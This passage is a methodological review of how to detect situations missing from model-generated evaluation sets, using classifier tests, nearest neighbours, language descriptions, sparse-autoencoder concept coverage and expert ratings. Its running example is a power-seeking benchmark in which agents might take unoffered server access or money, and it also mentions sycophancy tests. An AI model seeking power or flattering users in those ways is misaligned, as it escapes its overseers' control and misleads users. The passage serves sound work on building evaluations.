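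| Share of human-written items in the missing region | Best possible accuracy | Held-out items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 44 |
| 10% | 55% | 400 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 40,000 |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume a perfect classifier and leave out the items needed to train it. Even a perfect classifier would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power gives about 2,500 held-out items for an 80% chance of detecting the 5% gap at the usual significance level. A comparison of Dev's roughly 180 new questions per category with an equal number of human-written ones could easily miss a gap of 10%.

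Changing the classifier's cutoff can reveal smaller differences between the sets. Michel and Näf simulated two sets that were identical except that 1% of one came from an extra cluster. They trained a random forest classifier and tested it on 10,000 points from each set. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, it was right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. It gave 88 points a probability above 0.7 of belonging to the set with the extra cluster. Of these, 75 came from that set and 13 from the other, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 trials.

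A 0.5 cutoff hides a small region where the two sets differ, because the classifier is close to guessing on thousands of items elsewhere. But an evaluator who tries many cutoffs and reports the best will find differences that don't exist. The evaluator has to either fix the cutoff in advance or repeat the same search on shuffled labels to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

### From a detection to a region

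The classifier's probabilities also indicate where the sets differ. If *p* is the probability that an item is human-written, and the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each kind, then

density of human-written items / density of generated items = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Human-written and generated items are equally common around an item with *p* = 0.5, while human-written items are 19 times as common as generated ones around an item with *p* = 0.95. In the power-seeking table, the cell where a user offers influence in a chat has 15 human-written items and 30 generated ones, so an ideal classifier given only the cell would output *p* = 1/3, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.5. For the bottom row, it would output *p* = 1.

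If the training sets are unequal, the ratio must be multiplied by the number of generated training items and divided by the number of human-written ones. With 180 generated and 998 human-written items, a probability of 0.95 gives a corrected ratio of only 3.4. Without this correction, many ordinary human-written items would look like signs of a gap.

To turn these ratios into a list of possible gaps, an evaluator can:

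1. Divide the items into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat until every item has a score from a classifier that never saw it.
2. List the human-written items with the highest scores.
3. Group the listed items by the similarity of their embeddings.
4. Read each group and write down what its items have in common.

A single high-scoring item may only be oddly worded. But if twelve high-scoring items all put an agent in a position to take server access without being asked, the generated set may be missing that situation. If the twelve share only a phrasing, such as starting with "Would you", the classifier has probably found a difference in style. The generated items with the lowest scores are worth reading in the same way, since they show what the model wrote about that people did not.

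The ratios are accurate only if the classifier's probabilities are. About 95% of the held-out items that score near 0.95 should be human-written, but many classifiers are overconfident. Counting the flagged items from each set avoids relying on the exact probabilities. In Michel and Näf's simulation, the flagged group contained 75 points from one set and 13 from the other, which gives a ratio of 5.8 for the group as a whole.

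If the classifier is simple, the evaluator can also see which features it relies on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained classifiers to separate research papers by field. The word stems most typical of statistical learning theory included "inequ" and "tight", while those for Bayesian inference included "infer" and "markov". The most useful areas for telling happy faces from unhappy ones in photographs were the eyebrows, smile lines and lips. In a comparison of evaluations, words like "president" and "country" would suggest a topic that the generated set covers less often, while "Answer:" would suggest a formatting problem.

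If style alone separates the sets, the classifier will score almost every human-written item close to 1, and the scores won't show which items cover regions missing from the model-written set.

### When style separates the sets

Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran into this problem with images. They trained classifiers to distinguish photographs from the output of image generators, and accuracy was nearly perfect regardless of how good the pictures looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. The test could rank the generators after the researchers converted every image into features from a network trained to recognize objects in photographs.

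Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) show the same effect in text, with content held nearly constant. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, they wanted to determine whether a language model had been trained on a particular author's writing. Their method needs a second set of texts, similar to the author's but certainly absent from the training data, so they tried to generate one. They measured the distance between the real and generated texts with a classifier's AUC.

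The comparison involved two classifiers. One used only how often each word appeared. The other could also use word order and grammar. It was a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, with two layers and no earlier training.

| How the texts were generated | AUC from word counts | AUC from small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 paraphrased the originals | 76.2% | 99.0% |
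| GPT-4 completed shortened originals | 79.2% | 99.2% |
| A model trained to prefer natural text | 50.2% | 58.9% |
| A model trained on the author's texts completed short passages | 50.0% | 52.2% |

The paraphrases are the most informative case because each one restated an original text, so the two sets had almost the same content. The transformer still separated them nearly perfectly, partly because GPT-4 used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" far more often than the human author. A classifier could therefore reach an AUC of 99% between generated and human-written test items even if there were no gap in their content.

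In the third row, the classifier that used only word counts couldn't tell the two sets apart, but the transformer could. A score of 50% from a simple baseline therefore rules out only the kinds of difference that baseline can detect.

The result in the last row is close to chance, but the model's writing task was easy. Each passage was at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the model continued an opening that the author had written, which largely fixed the subject. A model that has to invent its own test scenarios has no such opening to work from.

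Zhao and colleagues also ran a human-against-human control by comparing two random groups of posts from one blogger. The AUC ranged from 52.0% to 58.6% and was generally higher when they took more passages from each post. Passages from the same post probably appeared in both the training and held-out parts, and the classifier could recognize the post because each one has its own subject. Test items have the same problem if a generator writes several variations of each scenario, as Bloom does, so all variations of a scenario should go in the same part.

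A larger classifier is not necessarily better. In one comparison, six classifiers had AUCs between 50.8% and 53.3%, and a small transformer scored highest, just ahead of a classifier based on a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on only 1,000 texts of each kind, and large models can easily memorize a set that small.

### Baselines for length and surface style

One way to see how much style contributes is to train further classifiers that have access to nothing else. Lin and colleagues did this with their case notes. Using embeddings, their classifier separated real from synthetic notes with an AUC of 0.966. They then looked for the cause:

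| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full embedding | 0.966 |
| Full embedding, with real notes chosen to match the synthetic ones in length | 0.965 |
| 16 surface features, such as length, punctuation, capitals and variation in sentence length | 0.822 |
| Number of words only | 0.554 |

Length explains almost none of the classifier's ability to tell the two sets apart, but surface style explains a good deal. A classifier that uses only 16 style features, and none of the words, reaches 0.822. The difference between that score and the 0.966 reached with embeddings does not measure the contribution of content. The embeddings also reflect style that the 16 features leave out, such as word choice, and some of the 16 features may reflect content. For example, email threads appear only among the real notes and probably have their own punctuation.

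Social workers used some of the same cues with less success. Eight of them each judged whether three notes were real, and they were right 15 times out of 24. Several expected AI notes to be too polished. That expectation worked for a long synthetic note, which seven of the eight identified, but seven mistook a short, clipped synthetic note for a real one.

Evaluators could make a stricter comparison by adapting Zhao and colleagues' method for detecting whether a model had trained on particular texts. To separate the effect of training from the effect of generation, Zhao and colleagues trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus signals from the model. They counted only the second classifier's improvement over the first as evidence of training. For one blogger's posts, the AUC rose from 53.8% to 55.6% if the model had trained on them and from 53.8% to 53.9% if it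 had not. An evaluator could train one classifier on style features and another on the same features plus a description of each situation. If the second does better, the sets probably differ in content as well as style.

This comparison can show a benefit from additional signals only if the text classifier alone leaves room for improvement. When the researchers used GPT-4's paraphrases, which the text classifier could already identify almost perfectly, the additional signals no longer helped, even for texts the model had trained on.

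Style differences between human and model writing also need to be compared with differences between human texts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scores texts on established dimensions of style and divides the average difference between human and model writing by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive human passages. An evaluator with test items from two human teams could compare the teams' styles in the same way before attributing a difference to the model.

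### Restating both sets in neutral form

The most direct control is to have a model restate every item in the same plain format, like the descriptions used with embeddings, and train the classifier on the restatements. A power-seeking item might become "A user offers the model influence over a school board. The model can only chat."

Mehri and colleagues similarly trained a classifier to tell real chatbot users from simulated ones, using embeddings of descriptions of their behavior. For each simulator, they held out 20% of the descriptions and averaged the results over five random splits. Accuracy ranged from 90.9% for UserLM-8b on coding to 99.6% for Qwen3.5-2B on writing. Even the lowest accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.82.

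Ranking the simulators by these accuracies gives a similar order to ranking them by cluster divergence, with rank correlations of at least 0.80 in absolute value. The two measures don't always agree, however. On coding, UserLM-8b was the hardest simulator to detect, but six others had lower Jensen–Shannon divergences.

The two methods also give different sizes for the difference. The classifier's 96.4% accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding is possible only if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the embeddings is at least 0.54, but the clusters gave 0.246. The cluster figure is lower because sorting the descriptions into clusters discards differences within each cluster. If simulated users are slightly more polite than real ones in every cluster, a classifier can use that difference, but the share of descriptions in each cluster barely changes. The cluster figure may be more relevant for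 finding missing situations.

High accuracy here is still not evidence that situations are missing. The researchers deliberately included communication style in the descriptions, which keeps much of what a coverage test should remove, and they report accuracy only for all six facets together. They also don't report how accurately a classifier can tell one group of real users from another.

Lin and colleagues' comparison of whole clients is closer to a style-free test because the numbers describing each client came from recorded facts, not the wording of the notes. For clients with several notes, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.929, so the difference goes beyond style. One likely contributor is that 42% of real notes recorded next steps, compared with 16% of synthetic ones. For clients with a single note, the AUC was 0.573, within the range expected by chance.

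Part of the 0.929 may come from how the researchers obtained the facts. A model extracted the real clients' facts from finished notes, while the program sampled the synthetic clients' facts before writing their notes. Having the same model restate both sets of test items, without labels showing which is which, would avoid this problem.

Restating can also leave traces of style, because the model may copy an item's phrasing or describe a longer item in more detail. An evaluator can check for this by having a model rewrite the human-written items without changing the situations, restating both the originals and the rewrites, and training a classifier to tell the two sets of restatements apart. The situations are the same, so accuracy clearly above chance means that the restatements still carry traces of style.

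### Nearest neighbors instead of a classifier

With small sets, it may be better to avoid training altogether. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a test that uses every item. They pool the embeddings of both sets, find the *k* nearest neighbors of each item in the reference set, and count how many of these neighbors also belong to the reference set. With *n*₁ reference items and *n* items in total, the expected count if the sets do not differ is

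*k* *n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) / (*n* − 1)

If 180 human-written and 180 generated items came from the same distribution, about 90 of the human-written items would have another human-written item as their nearest neighbor (*k* = 1). If 130 did, the sets would clearly differ. The evaluator could then list the human-written items with only human-written neighbors and read them in groups, as with items that a classifier scores highly.

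The total count is no more sensitive to small gaps than accuracy is. If the generated set has no items in a region that holds 5% of the human-written items, but otherwise matches the human-written set, the share of human-written neighbors rises from 50% to only about 51.3% in large sets. The test is also affected by any style differences in the embeddings.

Zakharov and colleagues tried this method on abstracts of research papers, some written by people and some by GPT-4. As the samples grew, the test missed the difference less often, and its error rate became low. The paper shows the error rates only in a graph, without exact figures. When the researchers set the threshold with a formula, the rate of false alarms could stray from the intended 5%. Setting it by shuffling the labels kept the rate at about 5%, which makes that version the better choice for evaluators.

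The test may also fail when the generated items are bunched together, as Lin and colleagues' synthetic notes seem to have been. In simulations with 250 points in each set, it was the best of five tests at detecting a second set that was more spread out than the reference set. When the human-written items are the reference set, the second set may be less spread out instead. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the nearest neighbor of a scattered human-written item will often be a generated item closer to the center. The count then falls below the expected value, but the test reports a difference only when the count is too high. An evaluator should also look for unusually low counts, or repeat the test with the generated set as the reference.

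## Describing the missing regions in words

An evaluator can work out which items to write next from a statement such as "no items in which the user gives terse orders", but not from a classifier accuracy of 80%. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, argue that detecting a difference between datasets is not enough if people can't understand it. Some of their tools explain a difference by example, in the form "Dataset B contains fewer examples that look like this", but the reader then has to guess which feature of the example matters. A human-written item in which a developer leaves a server password in a log file could stand for missing items about passwords, about developers, or about power that nobody has offered. Describing the gap in words requires choosing one of these, and the choice can be wrong.

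### Distinctive terms in each cluster

Mehri and colleagues sorted the clusters they had used to compare real and simulated chatbot users into three kinds. They called a cluster "captured" if it held real and simulated conversations in roughly equal numbers, "missed" if most were real, and "hallucinated" if most were simulated. They then extracted words and two-word phrases typical of the top 100 clusters of each kind.

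They scored terms with TF-IDF, a standard measure that favors terms that are frequent in one text but rare across the collection. In its usual form, the score of a term *t* in a text is

(number of times *t* appears in the text) × log(*N* / *N*ₜ)

where *N* is the number of texts and *N*ₜ is the number that contain *t*. To find terms distinctive of the missed clusters, the researchers took each term's score there and subtracted its average score in the other two kinds. They kept only terms that appeared in at least 50 descriptions. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro playing a user who wants code.

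| Clusters | Distinctive terms |
|---|---|
| Captured | "requesting alternative", "rejects proposed", "proactively corrects" |
| Missed | "message terse", "authoritative", "transactional analytical" |
| Hallucinated | "friendliness", "thanks awesome", "formal pleasantries" |

A developer could respond by asking the simulator for curt users who give orders. But someone first has to turn the fragments into a sentence, and "authoritative" could also mean a user who knows the subject well.

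Terms are also bad at expressing an absence. The defining feature of the bottom row of the power-seeking table is that nobody offers the model anything. If the descriptions of those items don't mention an offer, no term will stand out.

### Asking a language model to propose differences

A language model can write whole sentences instead. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built a system that works in four steps:

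1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and use its confidence to pick out typical items from each.
2. Show GPT-3 five items from each set and have it complete a sentence about how they differ. Repeating this with different items gives 60 candidate descriptions.
3. Draw 400 random pairs, with one item from each set, and have a second model judge whether the description fits one item better than the other.
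4. Rank the descriptions by how well these judgments separate the two sets, and keep the top five.

The researchers tested it on 54 collections of texts that people had already sorted into two classes and described. They counted a collection as a success if any of the top five descriptions matched or came close to a human one. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of the collections without extra training or the checks in steps 3 and 4, and on 61% with both. A system built on the 175-billion-parameter version succeeded on 76%.

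Some of the system's descriptions were better than the human ones. For example, several research teams had used one collection to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries, which matches how the collection's creators had gathered them.

In a collection of spam messages, the system found that spam contained more hyperlinks. The researchers then gave ten of their own messages with links to a spam filter trained on that collection. The filter marked all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links. An evaluator can test a suspected gap similarly, by changing only the described feature and checking whether the tested model behaves differently.

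The system is less suited to small gaps. If a missing region holds 5% of the human-written items, five random items include at least one from that region only 23% of the time. Current models can read hundreds of items at once, which reduces this problem, but small gaps still rank low. Even with perfect judgments, an accurate description of the region would separate the pairs only 52.5% of the time, which is also the limit for a classifier. A description such as "is longer" might score 90% and push the gap out of the top five.

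### Testing the descriptions on unseen items

A description may fit the items that suggested it and few others. In a later system, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, split each set in half. Their system proposed descriptions from one half and used a model to filter them on that same half. Crowdworkers then judged some of the surviving descriptions on the other half. Three workers rated how certain they were that the description fit each item, and the researchers calculated

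validity = average rating in set A − average rating in set B

If 30% of human-written items and 5% of generated ones clearly fit a description, its validity is 0.25.

The system produced 3,296 descriptions from 675 comparisons of texts, including airline reviews and political speeches. The researchers could afford to have people check only 21, which they picked partly because they expected them to pass. Thirteen passed a statistical test designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. The pass rate for all 3,296 would probably have been lower.

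The model's ratings exaggerated the differences. Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline, by 0.38 in the model's ratings but 0.16 in human ratings. In the five examples the paper discusses in detail, the model's figure was between 1.4 and 3 times the human one. This may be because the model rated the same half of the items that was used to generate the descriptions, because it marked descriptions as fitting too often, or both. An evaluator who uses a model to check descriptions can rule out the first cause by having it rate items that were not used to generate them.

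Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the system could ignore an irrelevant difference. They generated 300 pairs of sets that differed completely in one respect, such as language, and often only partly in another, such as topic. The system had to describe the less obvious difference. An evaluator faces a similar problem when every generated item differs in style from the human-written ones but only some situations are missing. The table shows how often the description was right when GPT-4 proposed it.

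| | Told which kind of difference mattered | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions checked by a model | 27% | 15% |
| Descriptions not checked | 8% | 5% |

Stating the goal and checking the descriptions both helped, but the best version was still wrong almost three times out of four. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model may do much better.

The number of descriptions also doesn't reliably indicate the number of gaps, because the system sometimes described the same gap more than once in different words. For example, it reported both rude, unprofessional staff and rude, unhelpful staff.

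### Comparing sets concept by concept

Another approach counts how often each concept in a long list appears in the two sets. The list comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the internal activity of a language model.

For each token it reads, a language model computes a list of numbers *x*, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. The autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list *a*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

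*a* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt list, σ is a simple function applied to each entry, and training sets the tables *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the lists *b*₁ and *b*₂. Training rewards an accurate copy but penalizes many nonzero entries in *a*, so each entry tends to become active for one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers call these entries features or concepts. The concepts have no names at first, so another language model labels each one after reading phrases that activate it and phrases that don't.

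Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method to compare sets of texts. They ran every text through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of the 65,536 concepts in its autoencoder became active, and compared the share of texts in each set that activated each concept. The texts can come from any source, because Llama only has to process them.

They first tried it on sets with known differences. GPT-5 scored the five concepts with the largest differences against the right answer, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for film descriptions from different genres and 0.8 for answers written in different tones. Some concepts were only indirectly related. For example, one of the top concepts for answers written in an organized tone was about transitions between questions and answers in educational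 material.

For sets without a known answer, the researchers relabeled the 200 concepts with the largest differences because the original labels could be bad. One model summarized the new labels in up to ten descriptions, and another checked each description against every text. In one comparison, Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models.

They compared this method with having a language model read pairs of answers to the same prompt, list the differences, then summarize or group them. The autoencoder's descriptions captured larger differences on average, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much. The autoencoder also gave more specific descriptions, such as asking clarifying questions, while the language model might list flawed reasoning.

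This comparison rewards large differences, so it provides little evidence about small gaps. In a more relevant experiment, the researchers hid ten texts with an unusual combination of features, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method found the combinations by looking for concepts that occurred together unexpectedly often. A language model that read the whole collection found them when the texts were shuffled into some orders but not others.

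### Checking benchmarks against a list of concepts

These comparisons still need a reference set. Bohacek and colleagues use the autoencoder's concept list as the reference instead, so they can look for situations that human writers also missed.

For each item *i* and concept *c*, they average the concept's activity over the item's tokens to get a score *s*(*c*, *i*). A concept's coverage in a benchmark is its total score divided by the average total for all concepts:

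coverage(*c*) = Σᵢ *s*(*c*, *i*) / average over all concepts *c*′ of Σᵢ *s*(*c*′, *i*)

A coverage of 1 means the concept is as active as the average concept. The researchers average a concept's coverage over all the benchmarks in a group and call the concept missing if the average is below *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.007. They call the lowest tenth of the remaining concepts underrepresented.

A concept's coverage is its total score divided by the average total across concepts, so it can change even if the concept's own items stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has four concepts with total scores of 6, 1.9, 0.1 and 0. The average is 2, so their coverage is 3, 0.95, 0.05 and 0. If a repeated heading raises the first total to 18, the average becomes 5 and the second concept's coverage drops to 0.38. Evaluators should therefore remove standard headings and labels before they use this measure.

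The main analysis used Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. A few concepts had very high coverage, including one about English Premier League football, while most had little. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts.

Most of those concepts don't belong in the benchmark, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick out the relevant ones. For example, Social IQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, had no items that activated a concept for instructions about how someone should behave. In a separate analysis, Gemini classified between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. The method doesn't need human-written items, but it relies on a language model to determine what a benchmark should cover.

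The researchers also applied the method to other benchmarks. In SWE-Bench, which tests models on fixing real software, compilation and computer security were among the most underrepresented concepts. None of the 12 software projects in SWE-Bench is a compiler or a security tool, so this gap is easy to confirm.

The researchers looked for pairs of concepts that rarely occurred together in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One pair combined Cuba with invasions or military conflict, and another combined historical events with the Middle East. These pairs suggested that MMLU had no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed both gaps. They don't say how many other suspected gaps they checked this way. The concept list had more than 150,000 entries, which gives over 11 billion possible pairs, so someone has to choose which empty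 pairs are worth investigating.

Pairs are still the most useful part of the method for behavioral tests, because a situation usually combines concepts. In the power-seeking table, the generated set covers both money, with 30 items, and agents, with ten. But only a check of combinations would find that neither the generated set nor the human-written one has any items in which an agent could gain money.

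### How well the findings held up

Bohacek and colleagues repeated their main analysis 100 times, dropping a random fifth of the items each time, and the coverage scores barely changed. This shows that the scores don't depend on a few items, but it doesn't test the labels.

They also repeated the analysis with the concepts of other models. Llama and Gemma gave some similar results. For example, both had a concept about factual accuracy among those with the lowest coverage. But the concepts that the researchers highlight as missing from the ten benchmarks were quite different:

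| Source of the concepts | Examples of missing concepts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The assistant explaining its limitations, regulatory compliance |
| Gemma 2 2B | Programming syntax, academic citations |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trigonometry, the word "opinion" |

The trigonometry result is hard to believe because one of the ten benchmarks is MATH, a large collection of competition problems. The label may be wrong, or the concept may respond only to a narrow kind of trigonometry while other concepts respond to the rest.

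Llama's concepts about the assistant may also be missing because the researchers measured concepts in these benchmarks' questions and not in the models' answers. A concept that becomes active when an assistant explains its limitations would rarely appear in a question. However, the researchers did include answers when they analyzed conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots, and a concept about rejecting inappropriate requests was still among those with the lowest coverage. Measuring only the questions may therefore not explain the whole pattern.

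Other checks concerned weaknesses in models rather than gaps in benchmarks. The researchers compared their results for Llama with those of AutoDetect, a tool that tests for weaknesses in 116 categories. Their method flagged 42 of the 43 categories that AutoDetect found weak, but it also flagged 73 others, for a total of 115 of the 116. It would therefore have agreed with almost any list of weak categories.

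They also tested Qwen3-4B for a weakness related to foreign names. The model solved a logic problem in eight of ten attempts when the characters had no names, but in only three of ten when they were named Omar and Mahmoud. The experiment did not include names more common in English, so adding any names might have had the same effect.

### Wrong labels and missing concepts

Wrong labels are especially harmful in a search for gaps. If a benchmark covers trigonometry, a correctly labeled trigonometry concept will be active and won't appear on the list of missing concepts, but a concept wrongly labeled "trigonometry" may be inactive and appear there. Suppose 1,000 concepts seem relevant to a benchmark, 50 of them are mislabeled and inactive, and 10 others mark real gaps. The list will then have 60 entries, and 50 of them will be false, even though 95% of the labels are right.

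In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the tests researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders. In one test, a model reads a concept's label and predicts which texts will activate the concept. A widely used autoencoder scored 0.84 out of 1 and scored almost the same when Chanin repeated the test. But Chanin could not check this test against known features, because the artificial data that had them contained no language.

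Chanin also cites a finding that random features score as well as trained ones on tests of this kind. This casts doubt on whether the model uses these concepts. That doubt matters less for coverage, where a label only has to predict which items activate the concept.

The choice of autoencoder matters more. Chanin cites other research which found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Two evaluators could therefore check the same test against quite different lists of features. Existing tests of autoencoders offer little help in choosing between similar ones. Only seven of the 34 measures in the audit clearly distinguished four variants of one design, and four of those seven measured only how well the autoencoder rebuilt its input. Two other families of measures were so unreliable that Chanin recommends against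 using them.

Concept lists can also leave out concepts that a test for dangerous behavior might need. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of their 65,536 concepts. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that made the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features.

### Turning a description into new items

An evaluator can test any description by rewriting it as a yes-or-no question and having a model answer it for every item in both sets. For example, "unprompted access" could become "Can the model gain access to a computer system that nobody has offered it?" People should check a sample of the answers, including some where the model answered "no", because a model that is too strict will make gaps appear where none exist.

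The evaluator should report the share of human-written items that fit the description and the share of generated items that do, not just the difference between them. A validity of 0.15 could mean that the shares are 15% and 0%, or that they are 45% and 30%. In the first case the generated set needs a new kind of item, but in the second it may only need more of a kind it already has.

A description can also be true but concern only style. To check, the evaluator can have a model reword, without changing the situations, the human-written items that fit the description, and then ask the yes-or-no question again. If the reworded items no longer fit, the description was about wording.

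Whether wording matters depends on the trait being tested. In a test of whether an agent takes server access that nobody offered, terse orders are probably just a matter of style. But in a test of sycophancy, a curt user who sounds like an authority may put more pressure on the model to agree, so leaving out such users could be a real gap.

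## Asking experts what is missing

Six cells of the power-seeking table are empty in both sets, so comparing the generated items with the human-written ones can't reveal these gaps. Someone who has run a company's servers or investigated fraud might quickly notice that no item puts an agent in a position to gain money. Psychologists have long asked experts to judge the content of tests, but in their best-known method the experts judge only existing items. To find gaps, evaluators also have to ask experts which situations a complete test would include.

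### Mapping items to facets

In psychology, checking content validity, or how well a test's items represent the whole of what it is meant to measure, starts before anyone writes an item. Haynes, Richard and Kubany (1995), in *Content Validity in Psychological Assessment*, recommend a long series of steps, which come down to these:

1. Decide what the test is for, what the trait includes and what it excludes.
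2. Divide the trait into facets, including the situations in which it appears.
3. Collect items from theory, earlier tests, experts and the kind of people who will take the test.
4. Match every item to a facet in a table, and check that each facet has enough items for its importance.
5. Have experts rate the items and suggest additions, then review the revised test.

A questionnaire on panic attacks, for example, has to cover their symptoms, how quickly they peak, how often they occur, how much the person worries about them and what happens afterward.

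Haynes and colleagues list situations among the components that test developers most often overlook. They describe one test that handled them well, a video-based measure of how parents discipline toddlers. Its developer asked 20 parents about risky things their children did. Another 30 parents rated how risky and annoying each one was. The developer then filmed 14 of the highest-rated scenes, such as a child riding a tricycle into the street.

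The right facets depend on the test's purpose. A depression questionnaire may be good enough for quick screening but not for planning treatment. A set of power-seeking items might be adequate for comparing chatbots but not for deciding whether an agent can access a bank's computers. Facet lists also go out of date. Haynes and colleagues give the example of 1960s systems for observing how couples communicate, which omitted aspects of tone and gesture that later research found important. Anthropic's 2022 questions are also dated, since none of them lets the model use tools.

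Facets of a human trait may not suit a language model. Ye and colleagues call this the problem of construct equivalence, or whether a trait means the same thing in a model as in a person. A psychologist's facets for power-seeking would probably include money and rank, but not control over one's own training or cooperation with copies of oneself. A table of facets therefore reveals a gap only if someone thought to list the missing facet.

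Test developers often don't consult experts. Haynes and colleagues reviewed 19 articles from 1992 to 1994 that introduced new questionnaires and rating scales, and found that only four drew on experts for items. *Content Validation Guidelines* (2024) reports that researchers in organizational psychology still check content validity less often than other kinds of validity.

### Lawshe's ratio

The industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe published a simple way to turn expert judgments into a number in 1975. Each expert calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *n* of *N* experts call it essential, its *content validity ratio* is

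(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. The table shows the results for a panel of seven and the chance of getting at least that many "essential" votes if every expert decided by tossing a coin.

| Experts who call the item essential | Ratio | Chance of at least this many by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 23% |
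| 6 | 0.71 | 6% |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.8% |

A minimum content validity ratio of 0.71, from a table that Baghestani and colleagues published in 2019, requires at least six of the seven experts to call an item essential. Lawshe's own table sets the minimum for seven experts at 0.99, so the vote has to be unanimous. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) reports that a colleague of Lawshe's calculated the table and apparently left no record of the method. Coin-toss odds would explain the 0.99, because the chance of getting six or more essential votes from seven coin tosses is slightly above the 5% significance level Lawshe used.

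Neither minimum helps find gaps, because experts can only rate items that exist. The *content validity index* is the average of all the items' ratios, so a missing item doesn't lower it. Suppose all seven experts call 96 of the 100 generated power-seeking items essential, but only four call each of the other four essential. Those four are the only items in which a developer offers an agent access to computers. Deleting them would raise the index from 0.97 to 1.00, even though the number of empty cells would grow from ten to eleven.

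Wilson and colleagues distinguish between whether each item reflects its facet and whether the items cover all aspects of the facet. Lawshe's ratio measures only the first. To check coverage, experts need to list situations in a separate step, preferably before they see any items.

### Ratings of generated and human-written scenarios

*Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lawshe's ratio to compare items written by GPT-4 with items written by psychologists. A situational judgment test describes a scene and asks what the person would do, much like a scenario-based test of an AI trait. In one item, two colleagues start laughing and whispering during the test-taker's presentation. Losing one's train of thought counts toward self-consciousness, while carrying on does not.

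Seven doctoral students in psychology rated a shuffled mix of human-written and generated items about self-consciousness, knowing that it included both. GPT-4 wrote seven items for each version of the instructions, and the researchers did not edit or select them.

| Items | Number of items | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 21 | 0.22 |
| Human-written, after screening for cultural fit | 10 | 0.63 |
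| GPT-4, basic instructions | 7 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4, with a definition of the trait and detailed instructions | 7 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4, refined version of the detailed instructions | 7 | 0.76 |

Seven of 21 items that GPT-4 wrote with the two better sets of instructions fell below the 0.71 minimum, compared with 14 of the 21 human-written items.

The comparison put the human-written items at a disadvantage because the researchers had translated them from German into Chinese. All seven raters rejected an item in which a guest is asked to give an impromptu birthday speech. They objected mainly to the answers in which the guest declines or shows reluctance, because people in China would feel strong social pressure to agree. Screening out items like this raised the average for the human-written items to 0.63. But the researchers screened using the same raters' scores, which would raise the average of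 almost any set of items. In pairwise tests, the best GPT-4 items did not have significantly higher ratios than the human-written ones, with or without screening.

Li and colleagues later had ChatGPT-5 write 200 items on five facets of personality, and another panel of seven students rated them. The average ratio was 0.71, and a quarter of the items fell below the minimum. Items on compliance, or willingness to give way to others, had the lowest average at 0.60. Compliance scores on a version of the test written by GPT-4 also had the weakest correlation with an established questionnaire, at 0.36. Haynes and colleagues note that low correlations can indicate missing content, but Li and colleagues suggest that they can also arise because a scenario and a questionnaire measure somewhat different things.

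The study provides good evidence that GPT-4 can write relevant scenarios when given a clear definition of the trait. It doesn't show whether the scenarios cover the trait, because nobody asked the raters which situations make people self-conscious and then checked whether the items included them. For example, seven scenes about awkward presentations could all have received a ratio of 1.

### People and embeddings as sorters

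Sorting hundreds of items into facets takes time, so an evaluator may want to use embeddings to do it. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025), in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, gave this task to ten graduate psychology students and five embedding models. The items came from two published tests of the same five personality traits, one that describes behavior and one that uses short descriptions such as "is talkative".

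| Type of item | Students | Best embedding model | Worst embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of behavior | 82% | 80% | 64% |
| Short descriptions | 72% | 97.5% | 75% |

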